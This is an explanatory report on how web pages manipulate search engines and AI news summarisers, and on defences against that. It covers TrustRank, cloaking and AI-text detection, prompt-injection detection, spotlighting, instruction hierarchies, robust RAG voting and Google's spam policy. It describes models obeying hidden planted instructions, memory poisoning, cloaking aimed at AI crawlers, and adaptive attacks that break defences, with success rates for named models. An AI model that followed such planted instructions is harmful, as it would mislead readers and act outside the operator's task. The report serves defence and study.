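| 1. Council (seed) | 2 | 0.150 | 0.038 |
| 2. Courier | 3 | 0.200 | 0.134 |
| 3. Forum | 2 and 4 | 0.170 | 0.151 |
| 4. False article | None | 0.072 | 0.102 |

The false article has 76% of the Courier's score under PageRank but only 36% under TrustRank. The company could raise the article's PageRank by setting up a thousand new sites that link to it, because every page starts with a small score to pass on. The article's TrustRank wouldn't change, because no trusted page links to the new sites, so they have no TrustRank to pass on.

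Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on the 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003, using 178 seed sites. They divided the sites into 20 groups by score and checked a sample from each. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam, whereas nearly 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam.

The Eastmere example also shows the main weakness, because one forum post was enough to pass some trust to the false article. Gyöngyi and colleagues had to exclude sites that host personal pages from their test, because so many different people wrote for them that no such site was good or bad as a whole. Liu and colleagues placed their test articles on similar platforms, where a stranger can publish under a trusted address. TrustRank can also make the opposite error and give honest new sites too little trust. More than a third of the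 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they scored zero unless they were seeds.

### Comparing what two visitors receive

The basic check for cloaking is to fetch the same page in two ways and compare the copies. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* describes a patented version by Marc Najork, in which a toolbar in the user's browser sends the search engine a short signature of the page the user sees. The search engine compares this signature with that of the copy its crawler received.

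Honest news pages often look different to different visitors. A newspaper's front page can change within minutes, and many sites build each page for the person viewing it. A check that flagged every difference between the versions two visitors receive would therefore flag most large news sites.

To detect pages that manipulate AI summaries, a tester could request a page once under the name of ChatGPT's crawler and once as an ordinary browser, then look for sentences that only the crawler received. This would have exposed Tenable's test site, which recognised the crawler by the name it gave. A more careful attacker could recognise the crawler by its network address instead, and then only the AI company could run the comparison properly.

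### What fluent text has changed

Generated articles don't repeat keywords or string random words together, so the measures Ntoulas and colleagues used reveal much less about them. For example, *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of Slovak web text, describes hundreds of apparently hijacked domains that carried the same health and lifestyle articles, machine-translated from Russian. The Slovak was fluent enough to pass ordinary quality checks, but the network was exposed because dozens of the domains had almost identical articles.

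Copying is also common among sites that pose as local newspapers. Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism*, took 40,000 articles from such sites and deleted any that were very close in meaning to another. This removed 76% of them, compared with 10% of articles from real local papers.

The researchers then trained a detector on what was left. Its F1 score, which combines the share of targets it finds with the share of its flags that are right, was 89%. But the score fell to 48% when GPT-4o mini rewrote the articles in a more journalistic style, and to 50% when Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Those were small, cheap models, and far better ones are now available. Training the detector on rewritten articles recovered part of the loss, though an attacker can respond by rewriting articles in another way.

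An article's structure may be harder to disguise than its wording. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) compared 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT with 11,250 AI versions, using features such as the order of the information and the kind of evidence. The detector's F1 score, averaged over human and AI posts, was 97.0%, and fell only to 96.1% after the models reworded their posts. But the study didn't test news articles, and rewording leaves most of a post's structure unchanged. An attacker who knew about the method could ask the model for a different structure.

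### Recognising AI-written sites

Judging a whole site is easier than judging a single article, because mistakes on individual pages tend to even out. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a system that reads 15 pages from each site and scores them with Binoculars, a free detector that measures how predictable the wording is to a language model. In tests on sites archived in 2014 and sites that the researchers had filled with LLM text, the system wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human-written sites and missed about 2% of the AI-written ones. With only one page per site, it missed about 15%. One of the wrongly flagged sites hosted the Bible, which appears so often in training data that language models can predict nearly every word.

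The system works much less well on sites made with newer models. In September 2026 the researchers made 67 sites with an updated AI tool from the website company Wix, and the system didn't recognise any of them. It also missed every site made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. When the researchers replaced Binoculars with Pangram's commercial detector, which NewsGuard also uses, the system identified all 67 Wix sites. Checking 100,000 sites that way would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. A large search company could afford this for the sites it shows most often, but a small aggregator probably couldn't.

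Even with these gaps, the system classified 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 as mostly AI-written. In 2025 the figure was 13.6% for sites in Bing's results for how-to searches, and Bing ranked the AI-written ones almost as high as the others. Many AI-written sites belong to ordinary businesses such as plumbers and clinics, so even a correct flag is weak evidence of intent to deceive.

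### Signs of a common owner

Rewording an article takes almost no effort, but giving every site in a network its own advertising account, software and registration takes more, so the sites often still share details that link them. Search researchers have long used similar signals. In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork examined domain records, links, near-duplicate pages and how quickly pages changed.

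Advertising accounts are among the most useful traces because they show who receives the money. He and Govindan found 18 AI-written sites on subjects such as recipes and home life that shared one Google advertising account. The sites had more than 290,000 posts between them, and each credited all its articles to one invented author. Another 32 sites carried no adverts but had the same source code, and all of them linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings. Shared software is weaker evidence by itself. Of 270 groups of AI-written sites with identical software, 93 used the same combination as sites that weren't mostly AI-written.

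Changes in publishing speed can also help identify AI-written sites. One comparison looked at sites in Bing's results that had a steady history before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, the Internet Archive captured 2.3 times as many new pages as before from the typical AI-written site, and 0.7 times as many from the typical other site. This measure is rough because it depends on how often the archive visits, and an honest newspaper may publish much more during an election.

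Registration dates quickly expose a careless operator, such as whoever registered 36 of the 37 candidate sites within eight minutes. But an attacker can buy an old domain, and about two-thirds of the AI-written sites in Bing's results had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. A gap in a domain's archived history is a better warning sign than its age. Around a third of these older AI-written sites had been nearly empty before ChatGPT's release or had no archived pages from 2020 to 2022, compared with about 6% of other sites.

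Software can also find networks by tracking which sites copy stories from one another. Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, collected 29 million articles from 4,076 news sites between January 2022 and July 2023. They grouped passages about the same story and used publication dates to estimate which sites were copying from which. One cluster contained 338 sites with names like southindynews.com. Domain records showed they all used the same registrar, and the researchers traced them to a single owner, Metric Media.

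That was a case study, so it gives no error rate, and nobody knows how many other networks the method missed. Matching text can also have an innocent explanation. *Infini-News* (2026) points out that a search that reveals a coordinated campaign also picks up newspapers printing a news agency's report, so an investigator still has to find out who owns the sites.

Links to a site also remain a useful signal. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that AI had written or edited text on 11.6% of pages on the best-linked domains in August 2026, compared with 27.5% on the least-linked. But the least-linked group also includes pizza restaurants, local clubs and personal sites, and most of its pages are human-written.

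All these checks identify groups of related sites. They don't help with the ferry company in the earlier profit model, which posts on other people's platforms and so has no domain, hosting or advertising account of its own to trace.

### Detecting planted instructions

A detector for planted instructions can search for familiar phrases, use a trained classifier, or use a language model to measure how improbable each passage is. Searching for phrases takes by far the least computation, but the results needed a lot of human checking when Khodayari and colleagues tried it on Common Crawl. Only 9,676 of the 20,350 pages their search flagged contained a real planted instruction.

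That is about 8 affected pages per million, and such a low rate causes trouble for any detector. Suppose one catches every affected page but wrongly flags 1 clean page in 1,000. In a million pages, it will raise 8 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. An editor who investigated every alarm would find a real instruction less than 1% of the time. The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

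where p is the share of pages with an instruction, s is the share of those pages that the detector catches, and f is the share of clean pages that it wrongly flags. The table assumes that the detector misses nothing.

| Clean pages wrongly flagged | False alarms per million pages | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 44% |
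| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 89% |

The phrase search wrongly flagged only about 1 page in 112,000, but more than half of the pages it flagged were false alarms because the pages it was looking for are so rare. AI-written sites are much more common, so a much larger share of a detector's flags can be correct. If a fifth of sites are AI-written, and a detector catches nearly all of them and wrongly flags 0.12% of the rest, about 99.5% of its flags will be correct.

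The rate of 8 per million is a lower bound, but even if the true rate were ten times higher, about 93% of the flags raised by the detector in the first row would still be false positives.

Articles about prompt injection also trigger many false alarms. Google reported that most matches in a simple search were harmless, and that many came from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles on the subject. A digest that discarded every flagged page might therefore omit a report warning readers about a new attack.

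Google used Gemini and human reviewers to separate real attacks from false alarms, such as tutorials on prompt injection, but it didn't publish error rates for either step. A detector could also require a second sign of an attack, such as white type or a tiny font. This should remove many false alarms, because many attackers hide their instructions while tutorials normally display their examples. However, it would miss instructions in plain sight, like many of those that Unit 42 recorded.

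Cost is less of an obstacle when a system checks only the pages it is about to summarise. But if an AI Overview drew on eight random pages, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 page in 1,000 would reject an honest source in about one summary in 125. Only one summary in 15,500 would contain a planted instruction.

### Why slanted but true text gets through

A fact-checker would struggle to fault the Alaska Navigator's article about Dan Sullivan, and these detectors would find little in it either. Ownership records can show that One Nation owns the Navigator, but not what is wrong with the article.

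Detectors trained on false news don't help much either. About 60% of the articles from sites posing as local newspapers passed all three fake-news models that Shahriar and colleagues tested. The models were trained on text that people had labelled false, and an article can mislead by omission without resembling that text. To flag Iowa Voice's estate tax article as misleading, software would have to identify what the article left out and decide that readers needed to be told, a kind of judgement on which editors often disagree.

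Software can measure slant across many articles. Hanley and colleagues estimated each site's politics from its attitude to the people and subjects it covered, and classified 88.2% of the Metric Media sites as right-leaning, even though they rarely wrote about either party. But such a score can't distinguish a disguised campaign site from a newspaper with openly conservative or liberal views. A search engine that demoted sites for slant would also demote many honest publications.

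### What wrong flags cost honest publishers

Error rates from large newspapers can make detectors look safer than they are. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) tested three AI-text detectors on about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from 2012 to 2017, before the public release of GPT models. The best, Binoculars, was right on 99.96% of them and wrongly flagged about seven.

Visokay and colleagues got much worse results on ordinary web pages with another detector, a free model from Pangram. They set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of human text in a standard test. On pages from before 2022, when almost no web text was AI-generated, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those mixing English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates instead of the writing. It could therefore flag most of a bilingual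 community paper's articles at once because of the site's design. Pangram's paid detector wrongly flagged only 2 of 20,100 older pages, so much of the problem is avoidable for those who can pay.

According to Visokay and colleagues, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found signs of AI use in roughly 9% of 186,000 articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local outlets. A filter that penalises AI text would treat a newspaper that uses an LLM to tidy up its report of a council meeting the same as a content farm, although they are doing quite different things.

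A detector's flag can do damage before anyone knows whether it's right. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had marked nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and Visokay and colleagues wrote that nobody had reached a conclusion. A prize can hold a review, but a small publisher that disappears from search results may not know which filter removed it, and it loses readers and advertising income while it tries to find out. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

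Wrongly removing a site may also hurt readers. If a filter removed the Eastmere Courier by mistake, the next search about the bridge could return only the ferry company's article and copies of it, without the one page that gave the right reopening date.

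## What can a summariser do when a bad page gets through?

No filter catches every bad page, and a stricter filter excludes a larger number of honest publishers, so a summariser also needs protections that work after a bad page gets through. Several of these make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, or limit the harm if it does, but false claims need different protections.

### Marking outside text

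Spotlighting marks the text of a page so that the model can tell it apart from its own instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Delimiting puts a symbol at the start and end of the article. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the Courier's headline might reach the model as "Harbour^bridge^to^close". Encoding rewrites the whole article in a code such as base64, which capable models can read. In all three, the prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

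An attacker who knows the delimiter can put it in the page so that the text after it seems to be outside the article. Datamarking is harder to fake because the mark runs through the whole text. The operator can also choose a character that ordinary text never contains, and delete any copies from the page before marking it.

The researchers generated 1,000 documents, each with an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. With no protection, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction in roughly 50% to 60% of its summaries. A warning in the prompt made almost no difference, and adding delimiters roughly halved the rate. Datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

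Datamarking did not harm performance on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at them, though GPT-4 still performed well. In a news summary, a decoding mistake could change a name or a date, so an operator would need to test encoding carefully before using it. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the test used only one blunt kind of instruction.

Marking suits news because it deletes nothing. Hines and colleagues point out that a model can also accidentally follow instructions meant for human readers. With marking, a notice telling residents to boil their water stays in the text, and the model can report it without treating it as an order.

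A related method repeats the user's task after each piece of outside text. According to *RAISED* (2026), neither this nor delimiting requires retraining or a second model, but repeating the task makes the prompt longer.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to give some sources of instructions priority over others. OpenAI's order starts with its own system messages, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tools such as web search. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the policy as a rule that the model applies to each source in turn:

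allowed answers = B ∩ C if any answer is in both, otherwise B

Under this rule, the model follows a lower-ranked source only if some answer would also satisfy the higher-ranked ones. Suppose a digest's operator asks for an English summary of under 100 words, and the ferry company's page demands German. No answer satisfies both, so the model should ignore the page's demand. But if the page demands a mention of the company's boats, a short English summary can include one, so the rule lets the model comply. The operator can prevent this by telling the model to follow no instructions in the articles.

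Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on exercises that each had a high-ranked instruction, a gap for a conflicting instruction, and a short program to grade the answer. A second model filled the gap with text meant to make GPT-5-Mini fail, tested it, and revised it. Some exercises contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

The training raised the model's average score on 16 tests of instruction ranking from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against people who adapted their attacks to it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Its science and maths results held up, but its answers became slightly less appealing, with its win rate against answers from OpenAI's older o1 model falling from 71% to 66%.

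Only a model's developer can do this training, but an operator can easily lose its benefit by pasting articles into the user's message, which gives them the user's rank. Articles supplied as tool results get the lowest rank. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, the company's guide for developers, lists pasted text in user messages among the things they may need to handle differently.

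### Structured queries

StruQ, short for "structured queries", tries to give an LLM something like the separation between commands and data that protects databases. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) explains that StruQ reserves special markers to separate instructions from data. A filter deletes these markers from outside text, so a page can't imitate them. The developers train the model on ordinary tasks and on examples where the data contains an instruction the model should ignore.

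SecAlign uses similar markers and a similar filter but trains the model to prefer following trusted instructions over untrusted ones. Both methods reduced the success rate of known handwritten attacks to almost zero.

They require retraining, so they suit a developer or someone running an open model, not a customer who rents access to GPT or Gemini. The separation is also weaker than a database's, because the model has only learned to treat part of its text differently. Attacks tailored to specific defences have broken several that looked strong, including spotlighting, StruQ and SecAlign, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and Pandya and colleagues.

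### Keeping signs that text is hidden

Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed planted instructions less often when they received a page's structure instead of plain text. An operator who can't afford the longer input could open each page in an automated browser and remove or label text that a reader couldn't see. On the fake council page about bin collections, this would have caught three of the four instructions that reached the model.

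Opening every page in a browser takes more computing power than downloading its code. The software would also have to check colour, size and position to catch text that is transparent, tiny or off-screen. Removing everything hidden could also delete legitimate text, such as a section that opens when the reader clicks on it.

### Limiting what the model can do

An operator can also assume that the model will sometimes obey a page, and restrict what happens next. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks by an AI system that tried to extract secrets from the model and learned from its failures. The paper reports that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary code that checked answers before users saw them let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

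Code can easily recognise secrets because the operator knows exactly what they are. For a news digest, code can check that every link leads to a page the system retrieved, which would block the phishing link in Tenable's test. It can also check that a rating is a number from 1 to 5. But it can't easily tell whether a summary has left out a rival's story or described a candidate too kindly.

The same limit applies to more elaborate designs. In CaMeL, from Google DeepMind and academic researchers, one model plans the steps from the user's request alone, and another reads outside text without access to tools. A page can therefore affect the content of a summary but can't add a step such as sending an email. This is useful for an assistant with access to someone's inbox, but a news manipulator usually only wants to change the summary.

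Even when the models are separated, the second should treat the first one's summary as outside text, because the summary can carry an instruction, as it did in Tenable's test of ChatGPT.

Permission to save memories needs particular care because the effects of a bad page can last. Chu (2026) warns in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a document retrieved in a routine search can change an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated conversation weeks later. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, so there is little evidence on how well protections against them work.

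The simplest protection is to block saving to memory whenever the prompt contains web text. This slightly inconveniences users who want the assistant to remember a source. Asking for confirmation is more flexible, but a general "yes" isn't enough, since some attacks hide the request behind an unrelated question. The assistant should show the exact sentence it would save and where it came from. The rule should also cover requests filled in by a link, because "Summarize with AI" buttons put their instructions in the user's message.

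### How Google combines its protections

Google combines several of these methods in Workspace, its email and office software. They help protect Gemini when, for example, someone asks it to summarise a newsletter in Gmail that contains a hidden instruction. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes fixed rules that can require the user's confirmation, clean up web addresses, or limit which tools the assistant may use one after another. Other protections are trained classifiers and language models that look for attacks. Google also trains Gemini to ignore instructions in outside material.

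If the system detects a problem, it warns the user. It may then summarise only the safe material or nothing at all, according to Google's help pages.

Google updates its protections as new attacks appear. It collects attacks from its own testers, automated tests, outside researchers it pays for reports, and public sources. Its staff reproduce each attack and add it to a catalogue, and software generates variations. Google retrains its classifiers on some of these variations and keeps others for testing. It can change the fixed rules much faster, by editing a setting, while it prepares the slower updates.

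Google measures how well a protection works by running simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the protection on and off. Gavish reports that model training has reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient, but he gives no figures. He also writes that prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Workspace isn't a news service, but an earlier Google post, *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the layered approach for the Gemini app as well.

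Leaving out suspicious material could help an attacker suppress news coverage. If someone posted an instruction under the Courier's bridge article, a filter that detected it might exclude the whole article, leaving the ferry company's version unopposed. A news system should therefore try to remove the suspicious passage and keep the rest of the page.

### How well current models resist

Anthropic's recent models resist prompt injection very well in some tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios with Claude Opus 5, and succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a test by the security company Gray Swan. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did at least as well.

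Google DeepMind found much higher rates in November 2026 with a more persistent attacker (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker, an AI system running on Gemini 4 Argon, tried to make a model take an action unrelated to the user's request. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

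| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The researchers switched off the protections around the Gemini models, so the figures show how the models perform without them. The actions were mostly harmless, and a model might have been less likely to carry out a dangerous one. The results depended heavily on the attacker's ability. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario. Kurakin and colleagues recommend several layers of defence instead of relying on the model.

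Repeated attempts also helped attackers in an older Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, that last figure would be 99%. The observed 63% suggests that some targets were much harder to break than others.

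For news services, a low success rate for a single attempt can be misleading, because an attacker can try many versions of a page against a public service and publish only one that works. That page could then affect every reader whose question retrieves it. However, the tests behind these rates mostly measured unwanted actions by AI agents, so they don't show how often a page could slant a summary.

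### Letting sources vote

None of these protections would stop the ferry company's false article about the bridge, but a summariser can limit how much influence any one page has. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called RobustRAG, in which the model normally reads one page at a time and answers the question from that page alone, or says it doesn't know. The system drops the "don't know" answers and combines the rest, so a false page can spoil only the answer based on it.

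For a multiple-choice question, the system can take a majority vote. Suppose the honest pages give a votes to the leading answer and b to the next. An attacker with k pages can't change the result if

a − b > k

because even if all k pages support the second answer, it stays behind.

Suppose a search about the Eastmere bridge returns ten pages, and the ferry company controls two of them. The eight honest pages all say eleven weeks. Since 8 − 0 is greater than 2, a false answer can't win, whatever the company writes. If the company controls six pages, only four are honest. Since 4 − 0 is less than 6, the guarantee no longer holds, and the false answer wins by six votes to four.

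The system could instead give each owner one vote. Suppose one of the four honest pages belongs to the Courier, one to a radio station that did its own reporting, and the other two to unrelated sites that copied the Courier. The honest pages then win by four votes to one. If the system also gives pages with the same origin a single vote, the Courier and its two copies count once, and the honest pages win by two to one.

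| Pages the company controls | Method of counting | Eleven weeks | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | Pages | 8 | 2 |
| 6 of 10 | Pages | 4 | 6 |
| 6 of 10 | Owners | 4 | 1 |
| 6 of 10 | Owners and origins | 2 | 1 |

The system needs information about both site ownership and copied text. If the company published one article and five unrelated sites copied it, counting owners would give the false claim six votes, even though all six pages contain the same article. If the company wrote six different articles for six of its own sites, a search for copied text might find six origins, even though one company owns all six sites.

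Owners and origins are hard to establish in practice, and a wrong match would take votes away from honest publishers. Even a correct match can discard evidence, because two newspapers in the same chain may have sent their own reporters.

Xiang and colleagues tested their method with the top ten Google results for each question and mostly assumed that the attacker controlled one of them. On a set of questions about current events, it answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. In tests of false passages and planted instructions, the method reduced attack success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

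The tests used Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, which are far behind current models. The method also takes much more computation, because the model runs once for each page or small group of pages and again to combine the answers.

Voting can also produce an outdated answer when the news changes. If the council moves the closure date and the Courier reports it first, nine older pages may outvote the only correct one. Giving newer pages more weight would help, but Xiang and colleagues don't rely on publication times because an attacker can fake them.

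### When there are too few sources

Voting fails in a data void. If a search finds only the Courier and the ferry company, the vote is tied. If it misses the Courier's article, the company wins. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can work only when useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, even a person couldn't work out the answer from the pages alone.

The version for short written answers has another weakness in a data void. It collects keywords from the separate answers and gives the common ones to the model, which writes a final answer without seeing the pages again. With the researchers' settings, a keyword must appear in at least this many answers:

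the smaller of 0.2 × n and 3

Here n is the number of pages that gave an answer. The filter is weakest when there are few sources. With five or fewer answers, a word needs to appear in only one of them, so a single false page can get its claim into the final prompt. With ten answers, a word must appear in two, but two pages from the ferry company could still get "two years" onto the list beside "eleven weeks". This version therefore gives less protection than the majority vote.

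A more cautious system could decline to answer unless at least two independent sources support a claim. This would stop some false answers but also many true ones, as NewsGuard's monthly audits suggest. A strict rule would also suppress the Courier's bridge story on the first morning, when the Courier might be the only newspaper with the facts.

Attributing each claim to its source is often a better compromise. The summary could say that the Courier reports an eleven-week closure while a ferry company predicts two years. Readers would then have both claims and a reason to doubt the ferry company's, but only if the system knew the company was behind the second page.

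That is a good reason to disclose a site's ownership in the text of an answer. Chatbots almost never did this in NewsGuard's election test. An answer could include a note that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, runs the Alaska Navigator. The note would be useful even when the article contained no false statement, which is when fact-checking helps least.

To tell readers who owns a site, a platform needs a database of owners that it updates as sites appear and change hands. It can't rely on the page alone, because an extractor may delete the footer that names the owner. For a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose operator NPR couldn't identify, the platform could tell readers that the owner is unknown and the site is five weeks old. An honest new local paper would receive the same warning about its age, but it could avoid the one about ownership by naming its owner.

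### Checking the finished summary

After the model has written a summary, another program can compare each claim with the pages it cites, then remove or flag any claim those pages don't support. Xu and colleagues used an LLM to check already published AI Overviews this way. The Overviews averaged 13 claims each, so a live system would have to make about 13 comparisons before showing each answer. At the error rates in that study, it would flag roughly one claim per summary.

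The check would catch invented details and some wrong citations. It might also catch a claim added by a planted instruction, unless the attacker's page made the same claim and the summary cited that page. But a faithful summary of the ferry company's false article would still pass. For important claims, the system could require support from a second page with a different owner and origin, though data voids would again be a problem.

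A checking model also reads the attacker's page, so it may follow instructions on it. The operator can limit the damage by accepting only a few fixed answers from it, such as "supported", "contradicted" or "not mentioned".

### What suits a small digest, and what needs a large platform

Someone who runs a digest of 30 feeds can use a short script to summarise each article separately, mark the outside text, and supply it to the model as a tool result. The model doesn't need permission to open links, send messages or save memories. Ordinary code can then check the links and attach the name of each source. With only 30 feeds, the operator can also look up the owners by hand and note which feeds mainly copy others.

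The choice of model also matters, because small digests tend to use cheap ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. An operator who prefers an open model should rely more on strict permissions, since attacks on the three that Kurakin and colleagues tested almost always succeeded eventually.

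A small digest can also be cautious. Its owner may not mind a note saying that a story has only one source, and can open the article if it seems important. Citation checks are practical for a few dozen stories a day, and take less work if the script checks only names, dates and numbers.

Only a large company can train a model to rank instructions, test it continually against new attacks, track the owners of millions of sites, and run several extra checks on every search without making people wait. It could save the most demanding checks for questions about elections, health, money and breaking news, or for answers that depend on unfamiliar sites. A news app with a few hundred approved publishers could maintain its own ownership list but would probably have to rent a model that another company has trained to resist attacks.

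## How have search engines and AI companies responded?

A search company can remove a page from results that millions of people and many AI systems rely on, while the owner of a small digest can protect only that digest. The search company's decisions therefore also affect whether a spammer earns back the cost of publishing. Google has fought spam publicly for more than fifteen years, and its rules and updates make up most of the record of how companies have responded.

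### From content farms to AI text

In February 2011, Google changed its ranking software to push down content farms, which at the time paid people small sums to write articles matching popular searches. Google said the change, known as Panda, noticeably altered the results of nearly 12% of US searches.

Google had a separate rule against automatically generated text, written when such text was easy to recognise. According to *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026), John Mueller of Google said in April 2022 that text from machine-learning tools broke this rule. Ten months later, after the release of ChatGPT, Google accepted AI text unless its main purpose was to manipulate rankings.

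Some marketers were already using AI for that. In November 2023 Jake Ward described an "SEO heist" in which he took the list of pages on a site that taught people to use spreadsheets and had AI write about 1,800 articles on the same topics for Causal, a start-up. Ward claimed 3.6 million visits. But Causal's traffic fell from about 610,000 visits to 190,000 between early October and mid-December.

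In March 2024 Google replaced its rule on automatically generated text with one on "scaled content abuse", which applies to mass-produced pages whether people or software write them. It also banned buying expired domains to exploit their old reputation, and placing pages on an established site mainly to benefit from its ranking. Elizabeth Tucker, a Google director, expected these rules and the accompanying ranking changes to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%.

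A penalty does less damage to a spammer who can recover quickly. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) tracked 52 search-spam campaigns selling counterfeit luxury goods from 16 brands over eight months, and compared their visibility in search results with their orders. Campaigns that lost visibility tended to lose orders too. Brand owners also had courts seize the shops' domains, but a campaign could redirect its visitors to a spare domain. The researchers concluded that search penalties and domain seizures could each disrupt a single campaign, but that search engines and brand owners acted too slowly and against too few sites to do much harm to the trade as a whole.

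Speed matters even more in news, because a false story about a vote may have its effect after only three days in the search results, whereas a handbag shop needs customers all year.

### What Google bans now

Google used to define spam as content designed to deceive people or manipulate its systems "in order to rank highly". On 15 May 2026 it extended the definition to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The old definition referred only to ranking, but an AI Overview can cite a page that ranks poorly. The change added no new rules, as the trade publication PPC Land (2026) pointed out. It made clear that the existing rules also apply to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

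The table lists the rules that matter most for news in the Google policy as of late November 2026, with examples of what might violate each one.

| Rule | What Google bans | What it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Text that people can't easily see, placed there only to manipulate search engines | A planted instruction in white type |
| Cloaking | Showing search engines and people different content to manipulate rankings and mislead people | A false article that only Google's crawler receives |
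| Scaled content abuse | Many pages made mainly to manipulate rankings, with little value to readers | A content farm that rewrites other sites' news |
| Expired domain abuse | Buying a lapsed domain and filling it with low-value pages, mainly to manipulate rankings | A farm at a defunct newspaper's address |
| Site reputation | Placing outside content on an established site mainly to benefit from its ranking | A casino page on a newspaper's site |
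| User-generated spam | Spam that users add to forums, comments and hosting platforms | The ferry company's forum posts |

The Pravda network's methods closely match those covered by the rule on scaled content. Google's examples include copying feeds, automatically translating the copies and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are. But the rule applies only if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings, and researchers still disagree about the network's purpose.

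The policy has no separate section on AI answers, so Google hasn't given examples of what counts as manipulating one. A hidden instruction to recommend a product clearly counts, but adding useful statistics to an honest page presumably doesn't. Much of GEO falls between the two, and site owners have to guess which techniques Google would treat as manipulation.

Google's specific rules also don't cover most false news. Its scam rule bans false information about a business or service, but the ferry company could post one visible, carefully written article about the bridge on its own site without breaking any rule in the table. Google could still treat the article as an attempt to manipulate AI answers, though it would have to infer the company's intent. The Alaska Navigator would be even harder to penalise, because the policy doesn't ban slant or require a site to name its owner prominently.

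Google's rules also apply only to Google's results. If a site sends ChatGPT's crawler a page with a planted instruction and sends everyone else a clean page, Google's crawler never receives the instruction.

### How Google enforces the rules

Google relies mainly on SpamBrain, its machine-learning system for detecting spam. According to Rijo, SpamBrain's demotions come without notice. Google's staff can also impose a manual action, a penalty with a written notice and a right to appeal. Google has never published the number of pages or rate of publishing that counts as scaled content abuse. This makes it harder for spammers to stay just under the limit, but it also prevents honest publishers from knowing where the limit is.

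A site that breaks the rules can lose its advertising income too. Google doesn't allow the adverts it supplies to appear on pages that violate its spam policy, and since December 2024 it has rejected adverts that lead to pages it has removed from search through a manual action. These rules would hurt a content farm much more than the ferry company or a campaign, which don't depend on advertising income.

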